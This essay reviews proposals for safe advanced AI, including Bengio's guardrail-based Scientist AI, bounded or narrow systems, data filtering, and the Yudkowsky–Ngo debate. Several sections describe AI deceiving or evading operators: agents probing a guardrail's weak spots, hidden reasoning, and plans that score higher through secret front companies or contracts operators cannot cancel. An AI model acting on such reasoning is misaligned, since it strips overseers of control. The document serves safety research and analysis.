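The designers fix a harmful event *H* and a limit on acceptable risk. They call a Predictor dangerous if running it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than that limit, compared with a system that never answers. Then they sort all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce into bands with similar training loss. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. At every step of training,

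P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The theorem follows because the probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all the bands, of the probability of being in that band times the dangerous fraction there. Each fraction is at most *C* × *R* and the band probabilities add up to 1, so the total is at most *C* × *R*. If one Predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training multiplied that by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If training could multiply it by as much as a trillion, the bound would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

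The argument therefore rests on *R* and *C* being small. Bengio uses the game of Go to argue that *R* is small. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argues that Predictors that successfully manipulate people are similarly rare. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. If seriously harming 100 healthy users takes 100 wrong safety judgments per user, and one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, assuming the mistakes are independent.

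Mistakes in a neural network are often not independent. If one network in ten thousand had a single flaw that made it underrate mental-health risks everywhere, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also require a minimum share of training questions to be about harm, so a network that underrates harm everywhere should have a high loss, which training would reduce. This requirement helps less against a narrow flaw that barely affects the loss.

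An appendix gives a more detailed bound on the dangerous fraction of a band after training:

exp(*K* + *K*′ + ln *N* − *d*Ψ).

Here *d* is roughly the number of independent ways the band's Predictors can differ, which is extremely large, and Ψ measures how strongly this makes dangerous patterns rare. *N* counts the patterns of error that would lead to the harm. *K*′ is the extent to which random initialisation already favours dangerous Predictors, and *K* is the extent to which training signals, such as gradients, happen to point towards them. Bengio and colleagues expect *d*Ψ to be far larger than the other terms, because harm needs far fewer coordinated errors than there are ways to differ. They acknowledge that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie along the directions in which networks of equal loss most often differ.

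*C* matters at least as much. Winning strategies in Go are as rare as Bengio says, but training finds them easily because it rewards winning. Rarity therefore protects people only if nothing in training favours the rare cases. Consequence-invariance removes the obvious source of such a bias, but the theorem assumes that no large accidental one remains. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and look for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

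A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about *C*. With unlimited computing power, *Q* becomes *Pₙ*, so the system is safe if a guardrail based on *Pₙ* is safe. This does not show that any Predictor people could train would be safe.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden aims. It doesn't cover people who use honest answers to do harm, mistakes from too little data or computing power, agents built on the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting.

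It also measures danger by *Pₙ*, the best estimate from the data, rather than by the truth. If the data contain no sign that a new compound is poisonous, a Predictor that calls it safe doesn't count as dangerous.

The rarity argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A first superhuman system might do its most valuable work in a few answers, such as the design of a machine, where one moderate error could be enough to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues would count that error as an honest mistake if the data didn't reveal the problem, but the harm would be the same.

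To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do. For example, a user couldn't ask how an expert chemist in the user's position would make LSD. The researchers also expect that access will need regulation.

### Objections to the design

One objection that Bengio and colleagues address is that sorting text into facts and claims means taking sides on whether moral statements can be true. They reply that it doesn't, because everyone can agree that a particular person said "torture is wrong". This doesn't guarantee that the system will reach moral truth. LawZero accepts this limitation and says that the Predictor can estimate whether an act breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle.

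Another objection is that the Predictor sees few plain facts about subjects such as history or politics, so its judgment of facts may not carry over to them. The reply relies on the Explainer's practice at judging whether claims are true, and on the assumption that facts usually explain what people say more simply than a separate explanation for each speaker would. That assumption seems reasonable for chemistry but is less secure where most of what people write reflects loyalty or fashion.

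Bengio and colleagues admit they only partly answer the objection about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect what it has learned. A network could learn that a plan is dangerous without this showing in its answers. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, the system's confident statements will be true, though it may answer "unknown" to questions it could work out. A guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason to block. For uncertain events, the builders would ask a question with a definite answer, such as whether the probability of harm given the data lies between 90% and 95%.

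However, the guarantee applies only to the questions that usually come up. Bengio and colleagues accept that any Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident about some rare questions.

They also consider the objection that useful AI must run experiments, search and use tools. They assign that work to the Scaffold. If a learned part chooses tools, they would judge it by whether it improves the Predictor's accuracy. An agent with more freedom would be a separate design and would need its own safety case.

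At Bengio's talk, an audience member asked what would stop an attacker who knew about the sorting from planting false data. Bengio replied that web text would enter the data only as a record of what people said. This doesn't protect against an attack on the sorting program itself. When asked which part was most likely to be hard, he named the meanings of the statements the Predictor has to judge. "The drug is harmless" might gradually come to mean something else, such as "reliable people call the drug harmless". He has arguments that this shouldn't happen, but can't rule it out.

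### Guarding other systems

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other developers' most capable systems. The Scientist AI would examine each action an agent proposed and block those that seemed too likely to cause harm.

Unlike a typical user, an agent under guard may search for the rare questions on which the guardrail is overconfident. Bengio says that developers will eventually also have to design the agents not to exploit the guardrail's weaknesses. A guardrail for an untrusted agent therefore still requires some of the work on making agents safe that it was meant to replace.

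A guardrail that understands much less than the agent will miss dangers in plans it can't follow. If it understands as much as the agent, people could ask it many of their questions directly and might not need the agent.

A guardrail somewhat weaker than the agent could still be useful because, like MONA's overseers, it only has to judge plans, not invent them. In mathematics, a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. But most real plans come without proofs, and judging what a new organism or financial system would do may be as hard as designing it. Proponents could welcome the conclusion that the agent is unnecessary, since they would prefer people to use the Scientist AI for research anyway, but the agent would still be faster and could take actions itself.

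### Evidence so far

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in the safety paper and list tests of their assumptions as future work. Some of the same researchers have published an experiment in which current language models could recognise noise added to their internal activations. Bengio and colleagues cite it as a sign that models may be able to tell when they are in training. The experiment supports their worry about existing methods but doesn't test their own design.

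Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and that LawZero would evaluate each component in turn. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

Bengio and colleagues describe several tests. Researchers could ask a model whether a claim is true and whether people say it is, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could also rephrase, translate or contradict a statement to see whether the probabilities stay consistent. Another experiment would train an existing language model on sorted data to see whether it reasoned more accurately and behaved more safely. A good result there would support the method but not fully test the design, which starts from a random network rather than one that has already learned to imitate people.

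## The case for systems able in one domain only

The Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because it has no goals. A designer can instead limit what a system can do. A program that can't model people or operate unfamiliar computers is poorly equipped to seize power, whatever its goals.

Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, develops this idea. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that people will neither slow AI development much nor learn to align arbitrarily strong systems in time. Developers could then build systems that are strong in the abilities people want and weak in the others that would make the combination dangerous.

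### Useful before dangerous

Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each ability and two thresholds. Above the lower threshold, a system can deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence. If it also passes the upper one, its combined abilities let it cause a catastrophe that nobody can interrupt. The region between the thresholds is the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", and the proposal depends on the conjecture that systems in this zone can deliver the main benefits safely.

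Suppose that only chemistry and persuasion matter, each scored from 0 to 10. A system becomes useful when its chemistry score reaches 8, and dangerous when the two scores add up to 12. A system with 9 in chemistry and 1 in persuasion is useful and safe. A system that improves equally at both becomes dangerous at 6 and 6, before it becomes useful. With thresholds like these, a system can be both useful and safe only if it is much better at chemistry than at persuasion.

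Nobody can measure a system's position exactly, so the proposal also requires that people be able to stop the system in time. This assumes that the system's effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable. Designers therefore state how large the effects can be and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the system's domain. The system counts as Bounded AI if these four answers together are enough to infer that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. The limits outside the domain should be stricter, because people have less control there.

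### A drug-discovery assistant

One of the proposal's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids (small lab-grown models of organs). It must understand the scientific literature, browse the web, turn what it finds into a chemical search, and design and troubleshoot experiments. It must not be good at modelling human psychology and social dynamics, or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. Mateusz doesn't sort the safety measures into the four parts of the test, but they fit them fairly naturally.

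| | Limit on effects | Chance to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | The search favours drugs similar to ones already tested, and simulated organs come first | A trusted person or a non-AI program assesses every experiment before it starts |
| Outside the laboratory | The system lacks the skills to persuade people or copy itself | Long animal and human trials come before general use |

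The first row is stronger because a reviewer who understands an experiment can easily stop it before it begins. In the second row, the assistant's most important product is meant to leave the laboratory. Trials catch many bad drugs, but some harms appear only after years or in patients unlike those in the trial.

The required abilities also tend to come with the forbidden ones. The programs that now read papers and browse the web well are large language models, which have learned a great deal about people from human writing. Mateusz replies that training for drug research needn't include politics or society, though imposing this restriction might require some progress in governance.

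Chemistry is a problem because much of what helps to find a medicine also helps to find a poison. The proposal calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that cause unacceptable damage, and gives medical research as an example. The same problem affects its programming assistant, which must write good software but be unable to plant vulnerabilities deliberately. This is hard because a programmer who knows how to avoid a vulnerability usually knows how to create one.

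### Many services, each with a bounded job

A collection of narrow systems could be general even if no single system in it is. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing range of services, such as translating a text or designing a part, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can produce a system for a job that no existing system can do.

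Drexler applies this to AI research too. Developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips are separate tasks, and none requires competence at everything. AI could therefore speed up its own development without any agent rewriting itself. Gathering resources or resisting shutdown would only make a service worse at its job, though he warns that the people and organisations using the services might pursue such goals themselves.

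Bounded AI limits what a system knows, whereas Drexler would limit its task and let a translation service know as much psychology, history and chemistry as it could use. The service would take in text and put out text, and he expects that optimising it for both quality and efficiency would make it use its computing power only for translating. This fits current practice better, since a general language model that translates one page and stops is performing a bounded service. But it gives up the safety that comes from limiting knowledge, so it depends on training having produced the focus he expects and on nobody giving the same model an open-ended job.

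Drexler also thought developers would have little reason to build general, self-transforming agents, because the services could do anything such agents could. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that leading systems have so far become more autonomous, general and intelligent. Drexler acknowledged that his own model has dangers, including that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers still need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

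### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, is the usual example of a system that is superhuman in one domain. Mateusz counts it as an existing Bounded AI. It could remove bottlenecks in biological research, and it won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own. It passes the four-part test easily because its output is a predicted structure, which has no effect until somebody uses it.

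AlphaFold learned from data about proteins, so it never acquired knowledge of people or computers, and its developers never had to remove dangerous abilities from it. This worked because biologists had spent decades recording the correct answers to a question that always takes the same form. Few of the jobs people would want a first superhuman system to do have such records.

A narrow training set doesn't guarantee harmlessness either. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, whose developers had left certain viral genomes out of its training data. When other researchers trained it further on those genomes, it improved at some tasks that have harmful uses.

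### Do abilities rise together?

Bounded AI is possible only if a developer can greatly raise some abilities without raising the rest. The overall record is discouraging. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observed that the most competent systems in any domain were general, and that the best models at mathematics and coding also contained knowledge of Roman history and home cooking.

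Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation between tests was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as tests of the same kind (0.79). Some of this agreement arises because the sample spans several years, and much newer models beat old ones at nearly everything.

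Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves a system's chemistry will improve its persuasion too. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at everything because developers pay to improve everything. Bounded AI is feasible only in something close to the contingent world. Both worlds would produce similar scores, but the article leans slightly towards the contingent one because a second, much weaker component picks out Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at agentic tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

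Leading models remain uneven. In early 2025, Mateusz noted that OpenAI's o1 answered PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested new models on 206 tasks in eleven domains, including biology, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, yet they judged it bad at software engineering. A bound has to be a weakness that the designer chooses and can rely on, but nobody chose these weaknesses, and they may disappear with the next release.

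According to The Decoder, Anthropic experimented in 2026 with reducing some cybersecurity abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the resulting model as ahead of its predecessor overall but similar to it in cybersecurity. That is modestly encouraging, because hacking and ordinary programming share many skills. But holding one ability level for a single release is much easier than keeping it low while a model's other abilities become superhuman, and Anthropic still added safeguards to block dangerous requests.

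### Specialists and generalists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a specialised system should outperform general ones in its own domain because it spends no capacity on unrelated tasks. The results are mixed. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools. But *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from the company Noeri, reports that an open model it specialised for particular jobs scored 66.0% on a finance and law test, against 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 40.2% for GPT-6.2 Sol. On a second law test it scored 40.5%, against 18.5% and 7.7% respectively.

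These are a vendor's figures, and neither rival was its maker's strongest model. Even if accurate, they don't show that narrow systems can match general ones, because Noeri started from a general model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Specialising a model improves it at one job without necessarily removing its existing knowledge.

Training a narrow system from scratch may sometimes fail altogether. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training networks to determine whether a set of sixteen binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. None of the 40 networks trained only on this puzzle learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the same puzzle for each of four groups of four digits, 27 of 40 networks succeeded, probably because they learned the smaller puzzles first and combined the answers.

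If real skills build on one another in this way, a developer may have to train a system broadly to make it good at a narrow task. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

A developer could instead train a general model and cut out the unwanted parts, but a model's abilities are not neatly separated. In the same study, the researchers tried to reduce a small Llama language model to one that only handled Python code. After some further training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed to matter least for Python. The researchers had more success with small puzzle networks, where an extra penalty during training removed one skill completely and kept another.

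### Leaving knowledge out

The best evidence that a model's abilities can be separated by domain comes from filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats, with no observed loss elsewhere. They also resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

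Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They wanted a model that knew biology but not medicine, which is close to the separation a drug-discovery assistant would need. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, declined slightly, and it lost nothing measurable in other subjects. The effect of the filtering grew with the size of the model.

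In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to predict such text badly. To restore the model's medical knowledge, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to put different kinds of knowledge in removable modules, so that one training run yields several versions of a model with different abilities.

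These results are strong evidence that developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject, at least at this scale, but they are less reassuring about a superhuman system. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if larger models learn from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The drug-discovery assistant has a web browser, so it could look up much of what its designers left out.

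O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. The most important abilities to keep out of the drug-discovery assistant are persuasion and insight into people. It would probably learn these from nearly everything people write, so a filter strict enough to remove them might leave little to train on.

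### The proposers' doubts

Mateusz lists the existence, size and stability of the Goldilocks zone among the open questions. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of intelligence that AI might share. But dyslexia and dyscalculia each impair one ability and leave general intelligence intact. A commenter on the proposal thinks it would be hard, with current understanding, to get a system that reasons very well in one domain but can't reason about general problems such as taking over the world.

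Another worry is that people might not know to interrupt a system before it acted, because it could plan inside its network or hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The proposal also depends on developers choosing to build bounded systems, and one company's restraint does little unless others accept similar limits.

The proposal's most serious restriction is self-imposed. Designers can limit a system's effects only in a domain they understand well, which rules out poorly understood domains with large risks. Mateusz names automated alignment research as an example. The proposal assumes that people won't solve alignment in time, but this restriction prevents them from handing the problem to the bounded system. The system could still do parts of the work that people can check reliably, such as writing proofs for a program to verify, but people would have to decide which proofs were worth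 having.

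## The case against aiming for a bounded first system

Critics object to relying on bounded systems for two opposite reasons. Yudkowsky wants a first system to have limits but doubts that the popular ones remove much danger. He thinks the danger lies in the search for a powerful plan, no matter who carries it out. The leading AI companies are instead building general agents, which they hope to make trustworthy by training them, watching them closely and correcting what goes wrong in each generation.

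### A plan without hands

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated this with Yudkowsky in an online chat moderated by Soares, and MIRI published the transcript. Ngo described a system that makes far better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to read, much like a superhuman version of Karnofsky's tool. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans it showed. He argued that if it searches through possible courses of action and outputs the ones that lead to a high-scoring result, they lead there whether a machine or a person carries them out. If the system designed molecular machines and output their DNA sequences, he saw no obvious difference in safety between having it send the sequences straight to a laboratory and having its operators retype them into an email.

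To show that the argument doesn't depend on the system having a mind, he used the example of a broken time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It has no desires and no feelings about people. But if the output that leads to the most paperclips is instructions for building machines that kill the programmers, it will emit those instructions.

A weak search for plans is harmless. Yudkowsky's example is a one-line program that prints an order telling Ngo to save the world, which is safe but useless. A plan that works must be hard to find, or people would already be carrying it out. Finding it takes an accurate model of many complicated things, usually including people.

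In his notes on the debate, Soares argues that such plans would overcome resistance. Suppose a plan for founding a company works almost every time anyone tries it. It must include ways to deal with rivals, perhaps by finding and exploiting their weak points. In general, a plan that reliably forces events into a narrow range has to correct for whatever pushes them out of it, including people who try to stop or redirect the plan. The operators therefore need a plan that corrects for every disturbance except their own changes of mind, which Soares and Yudkowsky consider very unnatural to ask for. Soares thinks the argument still applies if people and the system revise the plan together as they go, because the whole arrangement still has to stay on course.

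### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to do very hard work will be able to do much else. He compared a narrow superhuman system to one that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Someone could build it in principle, but training on red cars also teaches the skills needed for blue ones, so the first system that drives red cars well will probably drive blue ones too. Developers might train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He cited human evolution as evidence, since natural selection rewarded our ancestors for making hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants.

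Yudkowsky accepted that some work is easier to separate from agency. He thought a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent was plausible, because it could combine a huge number of memorised patterns with a simple outer search, and a program could check its proofs. Science is harder to separate, because people must judge the results and the system must model the real world. The system may also have to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. It wouldn't have to do this if it only analysed data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran.

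Commenting on Ngo's later statement of his views, Yudkowsky said he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe. AI has since produced very strong mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* lists, among other results, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This confirms that such mathematics can come before a catastrophe, as both Yudkowsky and Ngo had allowed.

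### Ngo's replies

Ngo agreed that a system has to reason about means and ends to write a good plan, but he distinguished this from choosing its own words as a means to its own ends. He gave the example of a planner that receives a description of a real or imaginary situation and returns a plan that would achieve a given goal there, without trying to change the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner is a coherent idea and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that anyone could give it a description of the real world, and it would then produce plans for the real world without any internal change. A plan that would kill or corrupt the planner's operators in the imaginary situation might also do so in the real one.

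Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. His reply doesn't show that training can't meet this demanding standard. He claimed only that the first training methods people find won't meet it in the short time available.

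Ngo also doubted that intelligence brings a drive for power. Humans evolved in harsh conditions and in societies that rewarded power-seeking, whereas training on mathematics or science rewards it much less. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he compares an AI trained only to answer questions to a chimpanzee, which is reasonably intelligent but was never trained to apply its intelligence to science. He expected that even an AI that could answer questions as well as a person would find acting in the world almost as hard as chimpanzees find science, unless someone trained it to act.

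Beth Barnes, who commented on Ngo's draft, thought it plausible that predicting the world resembles influencing it much more than surviving among chimpanzees resembles doing science. Developers have since turned text predictors into capable agents, which supports her view. But they did this by training the models to act, and Ngo's claim was about systems without such training.

Ngo thought most of the risk comes from open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards systems for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He worried less about systems learning from text or earning rewards for bounded tasks. Yudkowsky partly agreed about bounded tasks, but thought any safety would come from the tasks being bounded and hardly at all from people giving feedback on them. So although he criticizes limited advisers, he gives some weight to the limit that task systems rely on.

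Soares and Ngo differ most over whether the world needs forceful plans at all. Soares guessed that Ngo could accept much of the argument about such plans and still think weaker systems would be enough, with people doing what the systems can't. Soares expected that systems built on shallow memorised patterns would neither kill us nor save us. Ngo answered that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them.

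### Wanting without feelings

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The online supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3* states the chapter's claim that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. An AI "wants" something in this sense if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it has feelings.

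*The Road to Wanting*, also from the supplement, builds up to this from simple cases. A thermostat keeps a house between two temperatures, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. A digger wasp checks its burrow before dragging in a cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket away during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked again, forty times. Wasps from another colony gave up the extra check after two or three repetitions. A beaver whose twigs keep breaking can probably learn to look for different ones. Each of these copes with more obstacles than the one before, as a driver who knows the street map copes better than one who has memorised a list of turns. Training that rewards results will therefore tend to favour planning.

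This version is more gradual than the one Soares gave in 2021, when he expected a "phase shift" between shallow systems and forceful planners. The supplement says that a little planning helps an animal long before it reaches human ability, which is closer to Ngo's continuous range. If ability rises gradually, developers might be able to stop partway, at a system that plans well enough to be useful but not well enough to be dangerous. The book's main claim doesn't rule this out, because it is about superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes the book's definition of a superintelligence as a machine that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", which excludes a system that is superhuman in only one domain.

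The forum discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* contains a more basic objection, that a system might be very good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes without wanting any of those outcomes. It could tell people how to get more of X, or of Y, whenever they asked. The discussion also quotes an earlier comment in which Soares points out that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. A biologist can't list a year's experiments beforehand, because each depends on earlier results. This is a good reason to doubt that a single written plan could achieve anything very hard. But if people have to return to the system after every surprise, they can also decide each time whether to stop.

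### A drug and a rival

The strength of Yudkowsky's argument depends on what people ask the system for. Suppose they ask a system that cannot act physically for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and for a plan to stop a rival company from finishing a dangerous AI.

A system searching for a drug molecule ranks candidates by how well they bind and how toxic they appear, and no molecule ranks higher because it would deceive someone. The danger comes from harms the ranking leaves out, such as slow liver damage, or from a person who wants a poison. A harder search can make such side effects more likely, but a molecule doesn't behave differently during a laboratory test.

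The success of a plan to stop the rival depends partly on how people respond to it. If the plan works with probability *s* when nobody interferes, and someone stops it with probability *r*, its chance of success is *s*(1 − *r*). The numbers below are illustrative.

| Plan | *s* | *r* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly persuade chip suppliers to refuse the rival | 0.9 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Buy up the chips secretly through front companies | 0.9 | 0.05 | 85.5% |
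| Do the same, with contracts that the operators can't cancel | 0.9 | 0 | 90% |

In the second plan, the remaining 5% is the chance that the operators change their minds. The third plan scores higher because it prevents that. The ranking therefore favours deception and control, although neither is an explicit criterion. This can happen even if the system doesn't want anything, and the plan is dangerous before anyone acts on it.

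Limiting the system to proposing plans still helps, because the operators can notice the front companies and refuse. But this only works if they understand the plan. How the system scores plans also matters, as the commenter on Karnofsky's essay pointed out. If it scores a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, it gains nothing by fooling its readers. But if it scores a plan by what will happen once the operators read it, a version that hides the contracts in an appendix scores even higher.

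The subject of a request doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. The danger arises when the system ranks plans by a result that depends on people who might object. If people ask for a drug that a million patients will be taking within two years, the decisions of regulators and doctors affect each plan's score, and a plan that misleads them may rank first. If people ask only which companies supply a rival's chips, the system hardly has to plan.

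Yudkowsky's argument is strong against an adviser that accepts any request but much weaker against a system that can only rank molecules. He told Ngo that a later AlphaFold might be able to design molecular machines safely if that task were no different in kind from predicting how proteins fold, but he didn't believe the two were that similar. He also thinks no act weak enough to be safe would end the period of acute risk.

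### Learning from agents

AI companies are aiming directly for a general agent. MIRI's *The Problem* describes their stated goal as AI that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. *From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, also says that human-level general AI has become a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

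One argument against a bounded first system is that it would be less useful. "From AGI to ASI" describes recent AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, looked for new uses for existing drugs, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Much of this work takes many steps, each depending on the last, and a system that only answered questions would leave people to connect them. The paper estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI job will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. People would then be the slow and expensive part of any process that still needed them. Agents also help to train their successors, because as good text runs short, developers can train on data that agents generate by acting in simulations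 and in the real world.

Companies want agents because they are useful. The safety argument for building them, which is behind what OpenAI has called iterative deployment, is that developers learn how to control agents by working with them. A question-answerer never has the chance to misuse a password or to carry on after someone tells it to stop, so its good behaviour is little evidence that an agent would avoid either one. An agent can make such mistakes while it is still weak enough for people to find and correct them, as they did after several incidents in 2026. Developers can also use each generation to test the next. A company that built only bounded systems would have none of this practice when it first had to deal with a powerful agent, whether its own or someone else's.

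This case depends on developers being able to see failures. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty on which alignment might be as hard as building steam engines, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder. He thinks that if developers can detect and evaluate the failures, the problem is near the easy end and they can solve it. But he thinks it very possible that the problem is as hard as Apollo, and says the evidence so far doesn't rule this out.

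Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst failures to stay hidden. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from their supplement, points out that evolution could have given humans one overriding drive to have descendants, but instead gave them separate drives, such as a desire for hot meals. These drives served that purpose until people became clever enough to invent birth control. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful might acquire drives that produce helpful behaviour only until it has new options.

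Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can put a model in unfamiliar situations on purpose, see what it does and retrain it. But Yudkowsky's one-try argument still applies, because they can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take over the world.

Some companies also plan to have AI help solve alignment. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, which names OpenAI's former superalignment team and Anthropic, argues that an AI able to solve the problem would already be clever enough to be dangerous and deceptive. It also argues that people couldn't tell the AI's good solutions from bad ones or traps. In 2021, Ngo suggested that AI could become strongly superhuman at alignment research before it became strongly superhuman at seeking power. Yudkowsky thought alignment research was more dangerous than designing molecular machines because it involves writing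 AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

Solutions from bounded systems can also be hard to judge, as Mateusz acknowledged when he excluded alignment research from his proposal. Ngo is more hopeful because he thinks problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer and more concrete. If he is right, working with real agents should make people better at judging alignment research, which would support the companies' approach.

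### If bounded systems worked

If bounded systems did superhuman work for years and their restrictions held as they became more capable, Yudkowsky would have to give up his expectation that training for sufficiently hard work also produces dangerous general skills. He told Ngo that he would learn "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" from such a result. He had described one version in advance, a system that does molecular engineering but never learns enough to understand the big picture containing humans, and called it one of the more plausible miracles people could hope for. But he could keep his argument about plans, because a plan that succeeds by defeating resistance would be just as dangerous if it came from a stable bounded system.

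The companies would have to concede that much of the value they expect from general agents was available without them. The main advantages of agents would then be lower cost and convenience, which are weak reasons to accept a risk of catastrophe. The companies would also have to explain why they needed to learn about agents from the most capable models rather than weaker ones. They could still argue that someone will eventually build powerful general agents, and that years of work with bounded systems would have taught people little about how to control such agents.

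## Whether a restriction lasts as the system grows more capable

If restrictions held for years while systems became more capable, that would refute part of Yudkowsky's case, but a restriction could be lost in at least four ways. Training for a limited objective may produce a model that pursues something else. A system may develop goals as a by-product of ability. It may rewrite itself without the restriction or build a helper that lacks it. And people may turn a predictor into an agent by adding memory, tools and a loop.

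### Training for one thing and getting another

Developers train a neural network by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Several different goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour, so the goal a network learns, if it learns one at all, may differ from the one its developers intended.

The trading program scores each order on that day's result. Suppose its developers train it on thousands of simulated days, resetting the market and the program's account to the same starting point each morning. Training could produce a network that optimizes only for that day's profit. It could also produce one that optimizes for profit over ten years and has learned that its actions in this simulator don't affect the next day. Both would place the same orders and earn the same score, so training can't distinguish them. In a real market,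 positions and influence carry over, so the second network would begin to accept losses today in return for influence next year, while the first would trade as before.

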